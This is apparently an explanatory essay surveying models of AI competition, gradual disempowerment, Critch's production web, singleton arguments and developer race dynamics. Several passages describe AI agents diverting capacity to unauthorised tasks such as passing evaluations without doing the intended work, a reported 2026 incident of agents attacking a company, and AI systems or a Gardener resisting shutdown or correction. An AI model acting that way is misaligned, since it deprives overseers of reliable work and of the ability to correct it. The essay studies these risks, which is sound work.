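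The central assumption is that some weighted mix of the providers' aims is close to the user's. If U is the user's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' payoffs, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − U| ≤ ε

for every possible action and every state of the world. The number ε is the largest error in the mix.

Collina and colleagues illustrated this with a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies, and each one's payoff is the benefit to the patient, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, exactly one company gets the extra 0.3, so the average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The average therefore ranks the drugs as the doctor would, and ε is zero.

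Now suppose that an aligned system could teach the doctor the best action. Collina and colleagues proved that in any Nash equilibrium, the user then does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned system, minus 2ε. The proof has four steps:

1. Any provider could switch to the policy of a perfectly aligned system. The user would then learn the best action, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.
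2. In an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. Each must therefore do at least as well in the equilibrium as in the aligned outcome.
3. The same must be true of any weighted average of their payoffs.
4. One such average matches the user's payoff, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε in each outcome. The user can therefore lose at most 2ε.

The theorem becomes weaker when providers share a bias. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the three companies' average overvalues drugs by 0.1. The best constant splits this difference, so ε is 0.05 and the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. With 30 companies, the limit would be 0.01. But if every company gained 0.3 from any prescription, including a rival's, every mix would overvalue drugs by 0.3, and adding companies would not reduce the bias. AI systems could share a bias if their developers all trained them to win approval.

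The theorem also assumes a user who knows every provider's policy and reasons perfectly. Collina and colleagues have a second result for users who choose imperfectly, picking each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated value). This adds two possible losses:

- up to ln(n)/λ from careless choices among n actions
- up to exp(4λu) − 1, where u is the largest error in the user's estimates when an aligned system advises them.

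A larger λ makes the user more careful but also more sensitive to small errors in the estimates. With ten actions and a u of 0.001, the guaranteed limit on the combined losses is about 0.2 even at the best value of λ. That is a loose limit when payoffs run from 0 to 1, though the real loss could be much smaller. Another theorem covers users who test all the providers and then rely on the best one. It requires no assumptions about what these users can learn, but it still requires a mix close to their aims.

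To see whether such mixes exist, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then reworded its instructions up to 100 times to create slightly different judges. The best mix of these judges came much closer to the original than any single judge did. But a fitted mix can't do worse than its best member, because all the weight could go to that member. Rewording also tends to produce scattered errors, which cancel out more easily than a bias that all the judges share. More telling evidence comes from opinion polls, where a mix of language models' answers approximated people's answers better than any single model's did.

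### How prices restrain AI agents

Markets might also restrain a misaligned AI agent through wages and prices. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled an economy in which every firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent puts an amount b into an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work, and uses the rest productively. It chooses b to maximise

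m × profit + ψ × ln(1 + b/b₀),

where m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep, ψ is the weight on the unauthorised task, and b₀ determines how quickly that task becomes less rewarding.

When agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with. Firms would then hire fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less.

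In Pinter's numerical example, halving useful AI capacity lowers output by 13% but raises the profit from an extra unit of useful AI by 74%. That profit would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, because useful AI becomes scarcer within each firm. Falling wages therefore strengthen the agent's incentive to divert less capacity to the unauthorised task, but the incentive would exist without them. Both effects depend on the agent caring about profit. An agent that valued only the unauthorised task would divert all of the capacity, whatever happened to wages.

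The restraint weakens if diversion endangers the whole economy. As an example of harm beyond one firm, Pinter cites the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the model, if X is the total capacity diverted, a common loss occurs with probability

1 − exp(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys business income but leaves the agent's reward for the unauthorised task intact. An agent that expects a disaster therefore has less reason to do useful work. If the disaster reduced both rewards by the same proportion, this effect would vanish.

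With ξ at 5 and a loss that destroys 99% of output, the example has three equilibria.

| Capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | Expected share of income kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

Expectations can keep everyone in a bad equilibrium, as in the country of electric shocks. The more diversion agents expect, the less they gain from useful work and the more they divert, so low and high diversion can both be equilibria. The equilibrium between them is unstable, because a small error in what agents expect leads to a larger error in what they do. Raising ψ by about a fifth would eliminate the low-diversion equilibrium.

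Each firm's AI adds to a danger that all firms share, much as an unfiltered fish farm adds to everyone's pollution. Firms may therefore install too much AI, although Pinter also constructed a two-sector economy in which one sector installs too little. If all firms supervise their agents more closely, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful AI less profitable and cancels part of the benefit of supervision.

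To estimate how large these effects might be, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. The models' central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion, and the common risk added hardly any more. Their pessimistic scenarios led to much greater losses.

These estimates are weak evidence because the answer depends heavily on quantities that are hard to measure. In the numerical example, any ξ below about 2.9 guarantees a single equilibrium, but a value of 5 produces three. Agreement between several AI models is not independent confirmation, because they can agree as a result of learning from similar texts. The models were also estimating the behaviour of systems like themselves, and o3's answers to METR show that a model can behave differently from how it says it should. Pinter called the exercise exploratory and thought that measuring AI preferences would need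 careful econometric work.

### When competition helps

The two hopeful models start with AI systems that value part of what people want. The drug companies' systems value the patient's health, and Pinter's agents value the firm's profit. In *Moloch's bargain*, each seller gains only when the customer picks its pitch, regardless of the product's quality. Exactly one seller makes each sale, so no weighting of the sellers' payoffs reproduces the customer's interest in a good product. The sellers were prompted to be truthful, but training rewarded them only for winning.

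Competition is also more likely to help when users can judge what they are getting. A hospital could test several diagnostic systems on old cases with known outcomes and keep the best one. Collina and colleagues found that competition works in a similar situation. A voter who reads two speeches is more like the simulated audience, which had to choose between messages it could not check.

Even well-informed users can harm other people. If several AI consultancies competed for the bank's lending contract, the theorem could at best guarantee the bank good advice on making money, with no guarantee for the borrowers. A bank that cared only about profit would choose the team whose plan scored 5.5 for business over the single agent that scored 2, just as drivers preferred emissions testers who passed their cars.

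## What changes when AI replaces the people inside

The clerks at the bank in the consultancy experiment can refuse to process an unfair loan, borrowers can go elsewhere, and voters can elect a government that bans such loans. Arbital counted employees among the restraints on a corporation. If AI systems did the employees' work, that restraint would disappear.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second reason matters more, although it is harder to notice because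 nobody has seen a society without it.

Suppose a government cares only about its revenue. If it spends $1 billion on schools, the country's output rises by $5 billion, and a 30% tax brings back $1.5 billion. Then suppose people do only a fraction h of the country's work, and schools improve only that part. The government gets back h × $1.5 billion, so schools pay for themselves only while people do more than two-thirds of the work. Below that share, this government would save money by closing them.

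But being needed is not enough to protect people. Slave-owners needed slaves and treated them terribly, because the slaves could not withhold their labour. It is not always necessary either, since many countries support pensioners who will never work again. They do so partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Those motives could survive automation, although the younger people who now pay for pensions would lose their own bargaining power.

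### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2016, Alexander imagined an economy losing its people one by one. His example is a company that makes electric car batteries. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The customer is a mother who drives her child to football. The company pursues profit, but these people all want something else from it.

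The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the company's shares. Finally, the company stops selling to families and instead makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, railways and factories without serving any people.

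Alexander doubted that companies would lose their connection to people so easily, because the first companies must sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and people are the original investors. He could think of two ways for the connection to break by accident. In the first, a steel company accepts mining robots as payment, and a robot company accepts steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to make and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. Each generation could have 20% more robots than the last, and after 100 generations there would be about 83 million times as many. If a robot mined only enough ore for 9 tonnes, the loop would die out unless somebody else paid for it.

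The other possibility is a long chain of suppliers, each of which departs slightly from what its customer wants. If every company serves its customer 99% as well as it should and the losses multiply, the hundredth company in the chain serves people only 37% as well as it should. But the losses need not multiply, because customers at each stage can look for a better supplier.

Alexander thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around AI, so he did not expect this future. His essay describes what might happen if AI improved more slowly.

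Paul Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, took the slower route more seriously in *What failure looks like*. In the first part of his story, machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure, which may lead to a slow catastrophe. This is the target claim on a larger scale. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people might be unable to go back once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way of getting it done and the workers would be powerful enough to stop them.

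### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described in more detail how a network of companies could escape human control. His main story has six stages:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
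2. Businesses that keep human managers fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they no longer need outside suppliers. Critch calls this network the production web. Most of its members replace their remaining staff, with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that would have shown what the companies are doing.
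5. People receive a great wealth of cheap goods. This makes it hard to prove harm in court, because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.
6. People eventually agree that the companies threaten their survival. By then, the factories are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

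Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. A fast version takes about two years, during which automated organisations give away houses and publish praise of themselves on their own news sites.

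The story ends the same way each time because competitive pressure drives it, no matter who carries out each step. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and anyone who wanders off will rejoin the group. The group is an optimising system by Flint's test, but Critch advised against treating such a process as an agent. He concluded from the example that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave. Similarly, correcting or closing one AI company might achieve little if another would take its place.

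The software's behaviour is the weakest part of the story. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. A system loyal to its shareholders would presumably try to secure drinking water for them if they were running out.

Competition could still weaken the owners' control over loyal systems. Suppose one board reviews its software's decisions once a day, while a rival lets its software make a thousand deals without review. The first board may stop reviewing to keep up, even if every board would prefer that they all continue. This is the fish farm problem with human supervision in place of clean water. But loyal software would warn the boards of a coming disaster. For the story to end in extinction, either the software must be misaligned or people must fail to agree on a response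 to a clear warning.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over three systems that continue to function. Their argument does not require a production web that becomes self-contained.

The first is the economy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for more than a century. People therefore do much of the work and, through their spending, decide much of what the economy makes. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, people may have no other tasks to move to, and those who earn less will also have less say, as customers, in what gets made.

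Companies would have several reasons to replace employees with AI. They can copy an AI system but not a trained employee, and employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules. Students who expect machines to do accounting in ten years will not train as accountants, and the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to automate.

People might become richer during this process and lose only their share of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable even as the economy grows fast.

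Culture also depends on people, because a belief or custom survives only if people adopt it and pass it on. One that ruins its followers therefore tends to disappear with them. This protection is weak, since many harmful customs have lasted for centuries, but it limits the damage they can do. If AI systems could write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, an idea could spread even if it was disastrous for people.

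Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, which made the texts available as training data. Later, a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The example shows only part of the mechanism, because it caused little harm and was spread mostly by people.

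States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and do the daily work of government. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that risk for a ruler, and might let a government stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. Rentier governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens, who pay little tax, tend to take less part in politics.

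The comparison suggests that timing matters. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not depend on citizens' work. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them as officials, police and soldiers, so its example does not show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens at all.

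### How the damage spreads

States can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence among companies, states and the public can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company that grows by replacing workers can likewise spend some of its profits lobbying against limits on automation.

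A remedy in one system, such as the economy, can also put more strain on another, such as politics. Suppose machines do most of the work, and the government taxes their owners and pays every citizen an income. The income solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens who once financed the government now depend on it for food and rent, and it could threaten to cut off its critics. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

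Kulveit and colleagues add that the same incentives apply everywhere. Armies, companies and lonely individuals may all find that an AI system serves them better than a person would. Nobody has to plan the outcome, and the AI systems do not have to cooperate with one another.

### What this adds to Alexander's essay

Alexander's 2014 remarks about robot workers and political propaganda already suggested this. Kulveit and colleagues developed them into a general argument that dependence on people restrains the economy, culture and government, and that this restraint fails in all three together when AI replaces people.

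"Gradual Disempowerment" also describes an ending different from Alexander's two, in which each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. A company tells its software to cut costs, a ministry tells its software to process claims faster, and both are satisfied with the results. Making individual systems more obedient would not prevent this ending, and could make them more attractive as replacements for people.

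This also changes the role of the inference claim. Here, AI systems work inside the market, so evidence about how firms compete applies to them directly rather than by analogy. The argument doesn't need the agency claim, but it relies heavily on the selection claim, because it assumes that those who refuse to replace people will lose to those who don't.

How quickly they lose depends on what it costs to look after people who no longer work. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and each grows in proportion to the share of its income that it reinvests. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fraction f on its people. By the time the first has grown G-fold, the second is

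G^(−f)

times as large as the first. If G is 10,000, a country that spends 1% on its people will be 91% as large as its rival, one that spends 10% will be 40% as large, and one that spends half will be only 1% as large.

However, the cost of supporting people does not have to grow with the economy. If a country spent 70% of its initial income on keeping its people comfortable and never raised that amount, it would eventually level off at 30% of its rival's size. The rival's growth alone would therefore not eliminate it, but a rival more than three times as large could still take its land or threaten it with war.

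### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would not slide into this future so passively. He objected that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. For example, layoffs might lead to cheaper AI and more layoffs, but also to strikes, new parties and laws against automation.

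Jedlička listed several ways society could change course. People respond to what they believe about a technology, so even a mistaken belief that AI caused layoffs can start a movement. Those who feel a machine is restricting their freedom may resist it, while others grow attached to it. He imagined a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or relationships depend on AI, and radicals who want to stop it. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o might be early loyalists.

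Jedlička expected the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce different results from the looser American approach. He therefore predicted many different paths and doubted that the loss of influence would be global.

He calls the most dramatic possibility a social singularity. This is a break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, the threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, their reaction may redirect or stop its development, making the prediction false.

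This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default future. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and protest, but mostly to explain why they might fail. However, Jedlička's examples also show the limits of resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička accepted that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. Their bargaining power came from the studios' need for writers, a kind of dependence that AI might remove.

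The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance has the best chance while companies and governments still need the people who resist. Those people might keep some power even when they do only a small share of the work, since a few technicians can stop a whole factory if only they can repair its power supply. But if they wait to resist until the harm is obvious, companies and governments may no longer need their work.

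National differences help only if the more careful countries can compete with the others. Kulveit and colleagues feared that the countries whose people had lost the most influence might have the strongest economies, as in Critch's version with competing regulators. The growth calculation suggests that a modest level of care need not make a country uncompetitive, but strict limits on automation could leave it much further behind.

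In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) suggested another reason people might not resist. People know when they lose a job, but culture shapes what they want, so if their values shift, they may not feel they have lost anything. This is plausible for some people, but others change their values for good reasons, and both groups would look equally content. Jedlička's evidence of strikes and protests suggests that many people still notice changes they dislike.

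He conceded that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society's past success in correcting its mistakes does not guarantee success against more intelligent systems. He also thought gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. His paper widens the range of futures to consider but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

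By contrast, Critch estimated in 2024 that there is a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, a figure Kulveit and colleagues quote. This is one researcher's judgement, and the production web story provides no way to calculate it.

### Shares, votes and AI advisers

Even if nobody works, people could still own the companies. Alexander relied on this when he called humans the stockholders of last resort. Kulveit and colleagues answered with an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning the old sources of wealth may not be enough when new ones grow faster. But the aristocrats lost to other people, and an investor today can buy shares in the new industries. A more immediate problem is that many people own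 hardly any shares, so ownership would protect them only if a government redistributed it.

Votes and laws could also persist. A law that requires a human director to approve large transactions would stay in force even if a machine could approve them faster. But the director may understand the transaction only through an AI system's summary, and legislators may rely on similar systems to draft and explain laws. People would then still have the legal right to decide, but they would be much less able to judge what they were deciding. The laws would also work only if courts and police remained willing to enforce them against whoever controlled the machines.

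AI might make this easier as well as harder. Kulveit and colleagues proposed AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other machines. If everyone had one to advise them, people would almost certainly notice if they were losing influence. Advice alone would not be enough, since the fish farm owners understood their situation perfectly and still polluted. But the delegates could also draft agreements and detect cheating, and only a few parties might need to agree. A few governments control most of the world's military power, and none of them would gain from a process that ended in its own destruction.

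### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking the share of output that goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they proposed measuring how much popular content people still create, and for politics, how complex laws have become. They did not estimate these quantities. Sahoo proposed a cultural index that averages four scores: human production, human selection of what others see, contact between people, and diversity. Because an average can hide a collapse in one score, he would also require a review whenever any score fell too fast. He gave no values for the index either.

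Kulveit and colleagues cite measurements showing that the labour share has remained stable through electrification and computers. This is the best evidence in their paper that people adapt to new machines, but a stable labour share may give little warning of a change. In their simplified model, AI takes over one task after another, and wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

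## Ways out, and the race between AI developers

Measuring human influence helps only if somebody can act on the results. The farm owners could escape their trap by handing the lake to a single ruler, obeying rules that an outside authority enforces, or making and policing their own rules.

### Handing everything to a Gardener

Bostrom's singleton could be a machine, a world government, or a set of international rules that nobody can break. Alexander's Gardener would be a superintelligent singleton. In *When "Yang" Goes Wrong*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that Alexander had called the choice between tyranny and the traps hard, but by the end of his essay seemed willing to accept a substantial risk of tyranny.

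Yudkowsky makes a similar choice. He thinks somebody must use AI to perform a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a lethal system. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't advocate this and mentions it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. Carlsmith asked what else a group with that much power could do.

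People can escape many traps without a ruler. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish well enough. The first is coordination failure, as in the lake example. An agreement can end it, and Carlsmith was optimistic that better technology would make such agreements easier.

The second problem is that good values can themselves be a disadvantage, though often they aren't. Someone who wants happy people can gather resources in the same ways as someone who wants paperclips, and use them differently at the end. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith thought it could fail against agents he called locusts, which want only to grow and consume. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If it started from the same place as its rivals, that 1% would be enough to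 reach every new galaxy first. The rivals could not make a treaty with it, because it would already be getting what it wanted. Scruples about lying, or the need to protect fragile human bodies, could also put good agents at a disadvantage.

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require somebody to keep locusts from arising or becoming powerful. That is less control than a Gardener would have, but the prospect still frightened him. He compared it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He also wasn't sure anyone could do it. The people in charge would have to foresee every kind of dangerous competitor while leaving everyone else free to learn and change.

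### A Gardener with slightly wrong values

A Gardener also needs the right values. Yudkowsky, like Mowshowitz, believes that human value is fragile. For example, if a powerful optimiser cared about everything people care about except boredom, it might replay a single wonderful experience forever. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, applied to values. If Yudkowsky is right, a Gardener with slightly wrong values would be as disastrous as the paperclip maximiser.

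Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, asked why this argument wouldn't also apply to human Gardeners. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with life inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy nearly all value. By this standard, many people are paperclip maximisers to one another. If the argument is followed to its end, each person can trust only themselves, and only at this moment, because a book or a love affair might change their values tomorrow.

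Carlsmith did not accept that conclusion. He thought the premises were open to doubt, and that a great many people with such power would create something far better than paperclips. If small differences between people are not ruinous, that is also a reason to question how ruinous small errors in an AI system's values would be.

Some errors in a Gardener's values do much more harm than others. Suppose a Gardener divides 100 units of resources between art (a) and health (h), and people's benefit is √(a × h). The best division is 50 each, for a benefit of 50. A Gardener that cares somewhat too much about art and maximises a^0.6 × h^0.4 will choose 60 for art and 40 for health, which lowers the benefit by only 2%, to about 49. One that gives health no weight will spend everything on art, and the benefit will be zero. But this example allows only two uses of resources. A superintelligence could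 invent new ones, and even if its values nearly matched people's on art and health, it might disagree with them completely about the new uses.

A Gardener's mistakes would also be hard to correct. If the council on the lake sets its pollution charge too low, the water will still be dirty next month and the council can raise the charge. But a Gardener would resist being given a new goal, as the paperclip maximiser would, and no rival could force one on it.

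### Rules that rivals keep

The owners still compete under the council's $999 charge, which changes only what is profitable. But such a charge requires an authority stronger than any of the competitors, and no such authority has power over the United States and China.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that protected a shared pasture, fishery or irrigation system without handing it to the state or dividing it among private owners. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, lists the eight design principles that she found in lasting arrangements:

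- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- The people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- Monitors answer to the users.
- Penalties depend on how serious an offence is and on its circumstances.
- The users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves.
- In large systems, local bodies work within wider ones.

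Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, whose residents founded an association in 1483 to manage their shared alpine pasture. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up in summer than they could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because neighbours could see how much hay a family had, and the official in charge, who could fine offenders and keep half of the money, had a personal reason to check. The anthropologist Robert Netting found the villagers still enforcing the rule in the 1970s.

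Penalties that start low can still work if they rise with each offence. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Harré uses, informing on the other player always saves a year in jail. Suppose the penalty for informing is an extra 0.4 years the first time, 0.8 the second, 1.2 the third, and so on. Informing then saves 0.6 years the first time and 0.2 the second, but adds 0.2 the third, so a player who has learned this will stop. Starting low is useful where people make honest mistakes and meet again, but it would be dangerous in a race that a single violation could decide.

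Harré's example of a global self-governing system is ICANN, which has coordinated internet domain names since 1998 and survived the end of US government oversight in 2016. But ICANN's members want to follow the same rules as everyone else because anyone who leaves the common naming system becomes harder to reach, whereas AI developers might gain a great deal by breaking an agreement.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because civil and military uses are difficult to separate, inspectors cannot easily verify compliance, and newcomers need less to get started. Its main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries at war are a poor guide to what companies or peaceful rivals can agree on. Only a handful of companies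 are at the frontier of AI, which is one of the conditions that favour cooperation.

Cooperation isn't always good, either. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called it one of the most powerful forces in the universe in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), where his examples include a people overthrowing a dictator. But in a passage that appears in *Vitalik Buterin on Nathan Schneider on the Limits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that more coordination between two people can only help, while the wrong kind can do harm once there are three, because two of them can combine against the third.

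Ostrom's principles help to predict whether an agreement will last, but not whether outsiders should want it to. A well-run cartel, such as a group of fish farm owners who fix prices, follows several of these principles: it has clear membership, monitors its members and punishes those who cheat. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could make everyone safer, but it could also keep prices high and shut out smaller competitors.

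### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

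A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount t:

1. Its chance of winning rises by t/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains t × s × e/μ.
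2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added t to the risk of disaster. This costs t/n.

The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for three states of knowledge.

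| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any abilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams both raise the risk in this model. When all abilities are public, the most capable team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's AI therefore has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's ability, because they cannot find out that the race is close.

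Adding teams sometimes makes the race safer. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only weak teams take large risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, beyond favouring research in which rushing brings little advantage. They saw more hope in merging teams and in reducing enmity through shared projects and trust. In the table, halving the enmity between two ignorant teams removes the risk.

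The model also assumes that a team with an enmity of 1 is indifferent between a rival's safe success and a catastrophe that might kill its own members. Few people who understood the danger would rank those equally.

### When a state would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published in May, removed that limit. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. If either state loses control, both lose C.

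Take two equally capable states that expect the winner to get everything, so W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C).

This falls below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, and each state then does best to pause if the other pauses. If the other state races, pausing is best only when C is above about 8.9. Between these values, the states are in an assurance game, where each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. When C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.

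The thresholds fall when winning matters less or when the states are less sure what it takes to win. Roussel and colleagues represent this uncertainty by σ.

| Equally capable states | C needed to pause if the other pauses | C needed to pause even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If one state is ahead, the two can differ on whether to race or pause. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an advantage of 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. The leader will pause whatever its rival does if C is above about 1.4. The trailing state will race against a paused leader unless C is above about 3.6. So at a C of 2, the leader pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it.

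In this model, when both states agree to a "moratorium", one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but does so safely. A ban would leave both without it, and whether they would prefer that to an even chance of winning depends on how much they like the world as it is. The model also doesn't address how either state would know that the other has paused.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits on AI safety. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban. The paper's evidence shows that many people are worried, but the governments that would do the pausing have to see C as large.

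Experts' estimates don't settle this either. In a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave an average probability of 16.6% that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, less than half a percent of what the United States produces in a year. A superpower might well risk a loss of that size for a decisive advantage. The experts also expected practical safety measures to bring the probability below 10%, so they did not think the race was beyond anyone's control.

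### What AI developers did in 2026

The events of 2026 are a rough test of these models. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to how the most capable team behaves in Armstrong's model when all abilities are public, where it is only as safe as its lead allows. It is good evidence for the trap, because Anthropic adopted the stricter policy voluntarily and gave it up with its rivals in mind.

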